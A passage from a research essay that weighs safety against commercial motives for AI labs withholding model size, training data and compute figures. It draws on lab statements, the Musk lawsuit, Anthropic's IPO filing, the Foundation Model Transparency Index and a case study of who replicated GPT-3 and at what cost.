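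The GPT-2 decision is better evidence of sincere caution than critics acknowledged at the time. OpenAI told other labs how big the model was but kept the public from using it. A company guarding a commercial advantage would have wanted to hide the design from other labs, and might have let the public use the model. Altman told Stratechery that some of his colleagues had been very worried about GPT-2, and that it was probably safe but they didn't know. He regretted some of the language, which he could see had struck people as hype and fear-mongering, but believed the people who made the decision had good intentions.

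Thompson suggested to Altman that GPT-2, like OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm and its deal with Microsoft, both also in 2019, departed from the original vision. Altman said GPT-2 was quite different from the other two. He said OpenAI raised the money because it had worked out scaling laws and needed to scale. The distinction is convenient for him, but the published parameter count supports it.

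GPT-2 also makes the safety explanation for GPT-4 harder to accept. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet in 2020 OpenAI published its size, training tokens and compute in full. A defender can say that GPT-4 was so much more capable that even small help in copying it was dangerous. But if the danger of publishing these numbers grows with a model's capability, OpenAI ought to have shown some hesitation by the time it released GPT-3's.

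### Sutskever after GPT-4

OpenAI was a business by March 2023, when the GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding model size, data and compute. The report did not rank the two reasons. Sutskever ranked them the next day in an interview with James Vincent of *The Verge*, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing.

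Sutskever's statement bears more directly on the question than any other by a lab's leader. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and had believed since at least 2016 that safety could justify secrecy. The report published the day before would have let him cite safety, but he publicly put competition first when explaining why OpenAI had withheld the details.

There are two reasons for caution. First, admitting to a trade secret can partly serve a company's interest, because it implies that the company knows something valuable, and OpenAI needed investors and customers to believe that. Second, Sutskever said "not yet", and he told Vincent that the models were becoming more potent and that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake, so he plainly expected safety to become the main reason in time. His remark doesn't show which reason mattered more at OpenAI in 2026, but it does show that one of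 the people best placed to know thought competition mattered more in the month when the silence began.

### The lawsuit

In February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret from everyone except, he believed, Microsoft, for mainly commercial reasons. He made the allegation "on information and belief", which means that he thought it was true but didn't know it at first hand. Musk had founded a competing lab, xAI, the year before. His allegation agrees with what Sutskever had told *The Verge* but adds little evidence.

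OpenAI (2024) answered within a week in a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which Sutskever, Altman and Brockman signed. It quoted the January 2016 email to show that Musk had known the mission did not require OpenAI to open-source its most advanced AI. An ellipsis after the words about not sharing the science replaces Sutskever's parenthesis about recruitment. A note to the post cites the email itself, so OpenAI wasn't concealing the rest, but a reader of the main text would learn only the principled part of Sutskever's view. Musk's reply, "Yup", is good evidence that he wasn't deceived, but it doesn't rebut the claim that GPT-4's secrecy was commercial, because he was agreeing to a general plan seven years before OpenAI decided what to leave out of the GPT-4 report.

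Musk dropped the suit that summer and brought another in federal court, which went to trial in 2026. The documents released in the litigation are better evidence of motive than the verdict, because they include private messages the founders wrote when they had no reason to impress anyone but one another. The verdict concerns what OpenAI and its leaders owed to Musk and to the charity he had helped to fund. Whether a company broke its promises doesn't show whether it withheld a parameter count out of real fear or for purely commercial reasons.

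### Altman in 2025

By the Stratechery interview in March 2025, Altman was discussing openness largely as a business matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had just become famous with a free model that showed users its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI had kept its own models' reasoning hidden. Altman said the company had good reasons for this, but that hiding a feature had left room for somebody else to have "a viral moment". When Thompson suggested that OpenAI make models freely available, Altman agreed, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August.

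He also accepted that the company had been "too conservative in the past", but defended a little caution when nobody knows what will happen. He still thought there could be big risks in the future. But he said AI was now going to spread everywhere, and if a model did something bad, it wouldn't matter whether it was OpenAI's or somebody else's. He said he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could.

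Altman risked little by making these remarks, since by then openness was good for OpenAI's reputation and might have won back some of the attention that DeepSeek had taken. The remarks are still hard to reconcile with a safety argument for hiding model sizes, because Altman evidently thought that followers could soon get what they needed elsewhere.

A commercial motive fits his remarks better. He predicted that most models would become commodities, apart from "the very, very leading edge", and he thought a site with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the best model. On that view, a lab loses little by giving away its second-best work but should keep the details of its best work secret. OpenAI did much the same that August. It let anyone download the two open-weight models, which made their sizes public, and in the same week it released GPT-5 without disclosing the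 sizes of the models inside it.

### Anthropic

Six days before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a safety reason for withholding some research. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and it includes work that makes language models more efficient. Anthropic's other two kinds of research cover training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and checking whether the training has worked. The company had regularly released safety research, including methods that it described as economically valuable. A company that cared only about its rivals would have been more careful with those methods, although such papers also attract staff and build a reputation.

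The compute-optimal recipe clearly counts as capabilities research, since it is meant to get a better model from the same compute. Parameter and token counts are harder to classify because they describe a product and the passage doesn't mention them. But a lab that hoped to avoid speeding up others would have some reason to withhold them too.

Anthropic openly discussed the general idea of scaling. In the same post, it explained that more computation makes AI systems predictably better, and recalled that several of its founders had made this precise in 2019. It also gave the size of GPT-3, which the founders had led the effort to train while at OpenAI, as "over 173B parameters". In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic was spreading the idea hazard while withholding the data hazard. This makes sense if the idea was already too well known to contain, but Anthropic was also telling other companies why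 they should invest in large training runs.

The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere about its reasons is that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of putting it on the market. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by Altman's account turned OpenAI from barely a company into a big one in six months. Anthropic could not have known how much it stood to gain from a release, and it had been founded only the year before, so it may not have been ready to serve the public anyway. But holding back a working product is expensive, and few companies would do it for a reason they did not believe.

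Anthropic's commercial and safety motives are unusually hard to separate. The company argues that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need an organisation that can build them. By this reasoning, anything that keeps Anthropic at the frontier, including trade secrets, also serves safety. Its staff may well believe this, but the argument would justify any secret, so outsiders can't use it to tell why Anthropic kept a particular one.

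Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 that the company compartmentalised its methods for training more efficiently, so that only a limited number of employees knew about each. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he spoke of secrets worth $100 million that amount to a few lines of code, and asked the US government for more help in defending them against spies. Theft by a foreign government would be both a commercial loss and, in Amodei's view, a danger to the world, so his concern is consistent with either a commercial or a safety motive.

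His description does suggest which facts are worth keeping secret. A few lines of code are as easy to take as a parameter count, but much more useful to a rival that doesn't yet know how to train a model efficiently. Know-how, such as how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, is spread across many people, so it leaves a lab only if a group of them leaves.

### What Anthropic told investors

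In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

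Investors can sue over a misleading IPO filing, which makes outright falsehood less likely but also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights several that involve secrets. Hackers working for a foreign state might obtain proprietary information about Anthropic's models. Someone might take a job there under a false identity, or pressure an employee to hand over sensitive data. A software company with no view on AI safety could have given the same warnings, so they are weak evidence of why Anthropic keeps information secret.

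Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that, by Anthropic's account, models less than six months old had brought in over 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue, and that the company expected the differences between advanced models to narrow. When products age this fast, a secret that delays a rival by four months can cover most of the period in which a new model earns its money. The commercial motive is therefore strong enough to sustain the secrecy on its own, even if everyone at Anthropic also believes in the safety motive.

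Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints. Such an admission could put investors off, so it is a believable sign that Anthropic expects safety to put it at some disadvantage. But the passage is about measures that slow Anthropic itself, so it doesn't apply to withholding a token count, which slows only others.

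Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in his newsletter thezvi, was less impressed. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

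If Mowshowitz is right, the reason that Anthropic gave in 2023 is less convincing now. The company can consistently prefer that other labs advance slowly while it advances as fast as possible, but that is a wish to stay ahead, which an ordinary competitor shares. Any comparison of the documents should allow for their audiences, though, because each naturally stresses what its readers want to hear. A prospectus is meant to persuade investors that the company will make money, while *Core views on AI safety* was meant to persuade readers who cared about safety.

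### Google

Google has cited safety much less often as a reason for withholding its figures. CNBC reported in May 2023, when PaLM 2 came out, that both Google and OpenAI said they withheld details because the business is competitive. The same month, *The Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI work, had told staff in February that Google would share papers only after turning the research into products.

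In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on current and former researchers, described stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI lab. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before release. The researchers had a motive to complain, since their careers depend on publishing. But the two newspapers' accounts, two years apart, describe the same policy at different stages, and both match the reason Google itself had given. Neither article is mainly about model sizes, but a company that delays a research paper to protect its products has at least as good a reason to leave the token count out of a product announcement.

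Some people at Google may also have private safety reasons. If Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, wrote the email that Musk forwarded in 2016, he already believed then that too much openness was dangerous. However, he was writing privately to persuade a competitor to change course, and his warning was about open-sourcing AI in general.

### Copyright

A lab may also keep quiet because a full description of its training text would help people sue it. Most of the text that language models learn from belongs to somebody, and American courts have been deciding how far "fair use", which permits some copying without a licence, covers training. When Vincent asked Sutskever in his *Verge* interview whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply. Altman told Stratechery that it would be "very, very good" if the government declared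 training on copyrighted material to be fair use. Anthropic listed disputes over training among the risks in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The GPT-3 paper shows how a token count can end up in court. It gave separate totals for two collections of books without saying which books they held. When the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June 2023, their complaint compared the larger collection with BookCorpus, a known set of about 7,000 titles. It appeared to be about 42 times as big:

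42 × 7,000 = 294,000 books

They argued that only pirate sites had ever offered that many. OpenAI had published the totals three years earlier as a routine detail, and its lawyers would have had good reason to block another such table.

But copyright explains only part of what the labs withheld. The novelists needed a total for books. A single total for all the training text would have been almost useless to them, and parameter counts and compute would have been no use at all. A lab that worried only about lawsuits could therefore publish N, C and the overall D, and describe its sources vaguely. Meta did roughly this in 2023. Its first Llama paper, in February, named a collection called Books3 among its sources. The Llama 2 paper, in July, still gave the parameter counts and a total of 2 trillion tokens, but described the text only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI, Anthropic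 and Google withheld the sizes too, so they must have had another reason for doing that.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

The strongest evidence of a safety motive comes from decisions to withhold models, because a lab gives up attention or revenue when it doesn't release one. OpenAI drew a good deal of mockery for initially withholding the full GPT-2 model, and Anthropic gave up the chance to reach the market before ChatGPT. Both cases suggest that people at these companies feared what a released model could do enough to accept these consequences.

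No lab has had to make a similar sacrifice to keep a number secret. Withholding a parameter count avoids helping rivals, whether or not it also makes anyone safer, so a lab that cites safety is claiming credit for something it would probably have done anyway. Statements that cite competition deserve more weight because they are less flattering to the lab. In March 2023 Sutskever put competition ahead of safety when explaining why OpenAI had stopped publishing such details, and Google also gave CNBC a competitive reason for withholding figures it had just stopped publishing. The labs' own evidence suggests that they were often sincere about the danger of releasing models, but that competition alone was probably enough to make them hide the sizes.

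## Counts of what is disclosed, and what the pattern says about motive

Anyone can check which figures AI companies publish. Researchers based largely at Stanford University do this regularly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies, and the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the whole field. Companies concerned about safety would withhold somewhat different figures from companies concerned about competition, so these counts can be used to test their motives without relying on their own explanations.

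### How the transparency index works

A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as text, chips and money, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 per cent of them. Each company could then contest its score or publish more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

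In the index's 2024 edition, a company could earn the points for data size and compute by giving figures rounded to one digit, such as 4 trillion tokens or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI did not give even rough figures for GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the index's file on the model, gives it zeros for data size, compute, training time and hardware, and justifies each with the sentence from the GPT-4 report in which OpenAI declined to give details.

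The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The method changed each time, so the rise and fall may not only reflect companies opening up and then closing again. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. In 2024 they kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and on average each published something new on about 17 of the questions, so part of the rise came from asking companies for information.

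For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to prepare six of the 13 reports themselves, and those companies scored about half as much as the others, partly because outsiders can't find what a company has never published.

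The 17-point fall exaggerates the change because the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5 points, pulled the mean down. The nine companies that were scored in both years lost only five or six points on average, and the questions were tougher. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged about seven points more in 2025 than in 2023. No later edition seems to have appeared, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as current in October 2026.

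### Who disclosed compute and data size

The total score is a poor guide to secrecy about scale. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, although Anthropic earned nothing for compute or data size and DeepSeek published much more about both. Anthropic's total was higher because it scored better on usage policies, protections against misuse and similar matters. The answers to individual questions are more useful here, and the table takes them from Wan and colleagues.

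| Company and model | Total score | Compute questions met (of 9) | Compute for final run | Data size | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | yes | yes | open |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | yes | yes | closed |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | no | no | open |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | no | no | closed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | no | no | closed |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | no | no | closed |
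| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | no | no | closed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 4 | no | yes | open |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | no | yes | open |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | no | yes | open |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | no | no | closed |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | no | no | closed |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | no | no | closed |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run. They also disclosed data size, as did three other companies that let people download their models.

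The yes-or-no scoring makes compute look a little more secret than it is. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published both the weights and the amount of training text, so 6ND gives a rough figure for their compute, which raises the number of companies with known compute from two to five. The figure is rough because developers may train a model on some of the text more than once, and usually train it further afterwards. Meta also published the total running time of its chips, 7.38 million hours. Wan and colleagues counted this as a step back from 2024, when Meta had given the number of chips, but the hours are more useful for estimating compute.

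OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish enough for anyone to do this calculation. Wan and colleagues observed that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that the research group Epoch AI estimated had used the most. The two companies that disclosed everything, IBM and Writer, were working on a much smaller scale. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $2 million, and Writer said it had spent about $6 million on compute.

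Some companies gave the researchers reasons for leaving questions unanswered. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected competitive advantages. Google also cited trade secrets, but added that bad actors could combine FLOP and parameter counts to work out more of its methods.

### The AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts models instead of companies. It uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI compiles by hand, so it is not a census. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Training code is different from training-scale details, but disclosure of both has declined.

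Stanford HAI said that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts. The largest published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thought this flat trend probably understates the true growth. Published counts cover only the developers who disclose them, so when companies with some of the largest training runs stop reporting, the trend can flatten even if their models keep growing.

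The two Stanford publications are not fully independent, because Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, cites the transparency index's fall from 58 to 40 as evidence that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. The finding on parameter counts rests on Epoch AI's data and is the more useful of the two findings for this question.

### What each motive predicts

If labs withhold figures because the figures are dangerous, they should do so mainly for frontier models, where a copy could do the most harm. They should be willing to publish a model's figures once anyone can get a better model. They should also be open about weak models, whose figures were never dangerous.

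A lab protecting its business would withhold whatever could help a rival, even if no one thought its models were dangerous. It would publish information that attracts customers or does the business little harm.

The most quoted result, that the biggest models are the most secret, fits commercial and safety motives equally well, because a frontier lab has more to lose to rivals and more to fear from reckless imitators. IBM's openness is just as ambiguous, because the details of a $2 million training run are neither dangerous nor very valuable. Decisions about information that is dangerous but has little commercial value, or is valuable but not dangerous, are better evidence of motive.

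### Companies behind the frontier

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, is one such case. In 2024 it told the index's researchers that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, a figure that Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists as newly public. It also disclosed that the training had used 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about the compute DeepMind had used for Chinchilla in 2022, and a quarter of what Google had used for PaLM that year, so nobody could have used these numbers to reach the frontier.

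A year later AI21 gave neither figure for its new model, Jamba 1.6. It had stated compute, energy and carbon emissions in its 2024 report, but in its 2025 report it referred instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It had also previously given exact counts of 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. Now it named the types of chip but gave only a total of about 1,500, split roughly 60 to 40 between Nvidia and Google.

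AI21 had published Jamba's weights, so the model's size was public. Artificial Analysis' *Jamba 1.6 Large* lists 398 billion parameters for the larger version, with 94 billion active on each token. AI21 withheld both the token count and the training compute. Because the size was known, disclosing either one would have let readers estimate the other.

Competition explains AI21's choice better than fear of misuse does, because the ratio of tokens to parameters and the total compute would show other suppliers how the company spends its training budget. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation because AI21 gave everyone the weights, which let people run and retrain the model, and withheld two numbers that only describe how it was made. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-2 in 2019, when it was worried about misuse. AI21 may also have wanted to say less about its training text while courts were deciding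 copyright cases.

AI21's earlier openness had a commercial side too. In *AI21 Receives a Top Score on Stanford University Transparency Index*, the company told its business clients about its 2024 result, describing it as the highest among commercial general-purpose language models. Business customers have some use for such information, because they take on part of the risk when they build a model into their own products. The three top-scoring companies in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, but they are also well behind the frontier. Amazon has the same kind of customers and far more money for training, yet it scored only 39, so the type of customer may matter less than it seems to.

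Companies behind the frontier can serve as a rough control group because they have less safety reason to withhold data size and compute. Eight of the 13 companies kept their model's weights private, and four of those, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, were at or near the frontier. Of the other four, Amazon, Midjourney and Mistral withheld both figures, and only Writer disclosed them. This suggests that most frontier labs would withhold the figures even if nobody there had ever worried about safety. However, four companies is a very small sample, and Amazon is not far enough behind the frontier to be a clean comparison.

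Midjourney, which makes an image generator, earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, though it is hard to see how revealing the number of pictures it used could lead to a catastrophe. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for model inputs between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition assessed Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, while the 2025 edition assessed Medium 3, which customers could use only through Mistral or its partners. Mistral may have lost some of those points because it did not submit its own report in 2025, but a company that has started to sell what it used to give away also has an obvious reason to say less about it.

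DeepSeek, by contrast, published a good deal despite being close to the frontier. According to Lynch, its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and DeepSeek released the weights and the data size. DeepSeek may worry less about misuse than OpenAI or Anthropic, so its openness doesn't show that their fears are insincere. But in this small group, whether a company sells or gives away its model predicts disclosure better than the model's capability does.

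### GPT-4 after its retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, two years after its release, and does not appear to have published the model's parameters, tokens or compute since. By then anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, so GPT-4's figures could hardly have helped a reckless developer build something more dangerous than what was already free. OpenAI had also reversed a decision to withhold a model before, releasing the full GPT-2 within nine months. If danger had been its only reason for withholding GPT-4's figures, it would have had little reason to keep withholding them.

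But the commercial value of the numbers had fallen too, since a rival in 2025 would not have wanted to copy a recipe from 2022. The figures might still have been useful to rivals. A parameter count, combined with OpenAI's prices, would hint at the company's costs, and knowing GPT-4's size would make it easier to guess the size of its successors. The second use also gives a cautious lab some reason to withhold the figures, similar to Google's argument about combining figures.

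Habit may best explain why OpenAI still withholds old figures. Publishing them takes time, needs a lawyer's approval and earns nothing. OpenAI has also stopped disclosing facts that seem to have no value to anyone. In 2024 it got a point for naming Microsoft Azure as the owner of the hardware behind GPT-4. In 2025 it did not name the provider for o3, although Microsoft's role at the company was well known. OpenAI's continued silence about GPT-4 therefore weakens the claim that it withholds figures only while they are dangerous, but adds little evidence that competition is the motive.

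### Open models from closed labs

In August 2025, OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, for anyone to download. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, included 21 questions about documentation, worth up to 42 points in total. The average across 39 models was 26.9. Both gpt-oss models scored 31, tying three of Google's open-weight Gemma models and trailing only two Swiss models. By contrast, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 no points for basic model information, a category that includes size and architecture.

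OpenAI and Google evidently can document a model well, and they decide model by model whether to do so. This is evidence against carelessness as the reason they withhold figures for their best models. It does little to show whether their motive is safety or competition, because either would lead a lab to say more about its weaker models. The figures for a weaker model are less dangerous and less valuable, and a free model wins the goodwill of programmers who may later pay for a better one.

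Releasing the gpt-oss weights also revealed the models' sizes, so publishing those sizes was not a separate disclosure. Token counts and compute would be better evidence of openness, but a general documentation score such as 31 out of 42 doesn't show whether a developer disclosed them. Developers of open models tend to withhold their training text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Competition or copyright explains that omission more easily than safety does, since the developers had already released a working model.

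### Where value and danger coincide

One pattern at the frontier favours the safety explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on the questions about compute, but 60 per cent on those about risks and 80 per cent on those about safeguards built into the model. They were also two of only four companies that tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. This is close to Bostrom's recommendation to be open about safety work and more guarded about capabilities. But a company that cared only about its market position could make the same choices, because published risk tests reassure customers and regulators and give rivals little help in building a better model.

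Checking whether frontier labs withhold figures that are dangerous but commercially worthless would help separate safety from competition as motives, but hardly any training-scale figures fit that description. Any figure that helps a reckless developer train a powerful model will also help a careful competitor, and it becomes less useful to both as better models become public. Companies behind the frontier do have figures that are commercially valuable but harmless to disclose, and most of those that sell closed models withhold them. Competition is therefore a sufficient reason for silence, but this doesn't rule out that people at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have withheld their figures for safety alone.

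A frontier lab could provide better evidence of its motive by promising to publish a model's parameter count, token count and training compute once open-weight models have overtaken it. Keeping the promise would add little safety risk, and a lab that refused to make it would have to explain what danger remained.

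## Case studies of who copied GPT-3, and how

GPT-3 is the best-documented example of a model that many developers tried to match, so it helps show whether secrecy slows them. OpenAI published its size, training tokens and compute in May 2020, but withheld the weights, training code and training text. Two years later, research fellow Ben Cottier investigated who had built something comparable, how long it had taken them, and what had helped or hindered them. He reported his findings in the winter of 2022–23 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

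### How Cottier made his estimates

Cottier started from a database of machine-learning systems and picked out the language models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. As he explained in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he left out models that use only part of their parameters on each token. He also asked people in the field, including Connor Leahy, what he had missed. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed to replicate GPT-3.

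He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like". The other two, PanGu-α from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, were clearly weaker. He kept them because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model, and failed attempts can show what a developer lacked.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He read papers and other public documents, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 people. By Rethink Priorities' count, roughly 17 of them had experience developing large language models and 13 worked on AI governance. Nobody can observe how long a project would have taken under other conditions, so for each such question he gave a best guess and a range he thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. When he had no systematic way to work out the range, he based it on what he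 would be willing to bet.

His estimate for hyperparameters shows how this worked. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers, the width of each layer and the learning rate. Layers and width determine the parameter count, so a lab that publishes its hyperparameters reveals the model's size and a good deal more. Cottier's own first guess was that finding good settings takes 35 per cent of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry lab thought it was more like 10 per cent. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own:

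(3 × 10 + 35) / 4 ≈ 16 per cent

He then halved this to 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent, because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. He estimated that Meta spent about $6 million in total on compute to replicate GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs. A simulation combining the ranges for both estimates gave a saving of $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

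Much of the answer depends on the halving, which rests on his judgement alone. But even without the halving, the saving would have been only about a sixth of the compute.

### What the copiers had and what they lacked

| What OpenAI did | Effect on followers | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the hyperparameters | Saved compute for anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8 per cent | 1–20 per cent |
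| Published the hyperparameters | Shortened GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Withheld the training code | Delayed Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Withheld the training text and the code to process it | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Showed that GPT-3 worked | Sped up Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |

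EleutherAI began writing the code for GPT-NeoX in December 2020 and released the 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. It based its hyperparameters on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Cottier's detailed analysis puts the time saved at two weeks, but the Rethink Priorities summary puts it at one month, with a range of zero to three months. The discrepancy suggests that such estimates are rough. Either figure is small for a project that took more than a year, although most contributors worked on it far less than full time.

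EleutherAI's project fell short of GPT-3 mainly for lack of chips. The cloud company CoreWeave lent EleutherAI hardware for free in return for having it tested, but CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage limited what it could offer. The model used less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, its main contributor, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 with enough chips. Cottier suspected this was overconfident, since the team had never faced the problems that appear at full scale.

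Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to learn as much as possible. It had also worked through the published scaling laws, and then "took our best guess and probably got a bit lucky". Publication policies don't cover such conversations, so EleutherAI could have learned some of GPT-3's settings from them even if OpenAI had left those settings out of the paper.

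Meta had far more money and experience. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper by Cottier's count, it announced OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 with the same number of parameters. A core team of 11 people took an estimated 78 days to produce the model, including 33 days of training. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3's, mostly because Meta used newer Nvidia chips. Waiting two years saved Meta roughly $10 million on a single run, more than twenty times what Cottier thought the published hyperparameters were worth.

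Even with those settings, Meta probably did not match the original. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just within Cottier's limit for a successful replication. Several readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse. Cottier agreed that he would probably not have counted it as a success if he had started the project later. Meta had OpenAI's published figures, a capable team and millions of dollars, so its apparent shortfall is perhaps the best evidence in the study that a model's published figures are only a small part of what a developer needs to build it.

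BigScience, an open collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022 and let anyone download the weights. French state research agencies gave the project about €3 million worth of computing on a public supercomputer. Cottier later added a note that BLOOM, like OPT, was very likely a good deal weaker than GPT-3.

OpenAI also did not disclose the software it used to spread GPT-3 across many chips. Other developers had to solve that problem again, but they had help from engineers at Nvidia, who published a tool for it, Megatron-LM, and in April 2021 a paper on using it with thousands of chips. EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience and AI21 Labs all built on the code. Nvidia had an obvious reason to share the code, which encourages people to train large models on Nvidia's chips. Cottier called this sort of process a "diffusion cascade", in which other people gradually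 publish the tools, datasets and methods that the original developer withheld, until building the model is much easier.

### Why Google and DeepMind were late

EleutherAI knew what it wanted to build but couldn't get the chips. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but were held back by not appreciating how useful it would be and how predictably models would improve with size.

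The main evidence is what each lab did next. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, then moved quickly once it had made scaling a priority. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said labs like Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority.

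Turc also gave Cottier his best counter-evidence. She did not think GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers, only that it was an impressive piece of engineering. Cottier took account of this when he estimated that knowing about GPT-3 had brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months. He began by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people would have expected. The average trend in training compute suggested 25 months, the upper edge of the trend suggested 2, and a researcher who had trained large models suggested about 12. He weighted these at 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

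0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut the figure to six months, partly because of Turc's remarks and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018. He widened the range to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. Still, people at both companies told him things that fit the general finding, which also explains why two organisations with more resources than OpenAI came later.

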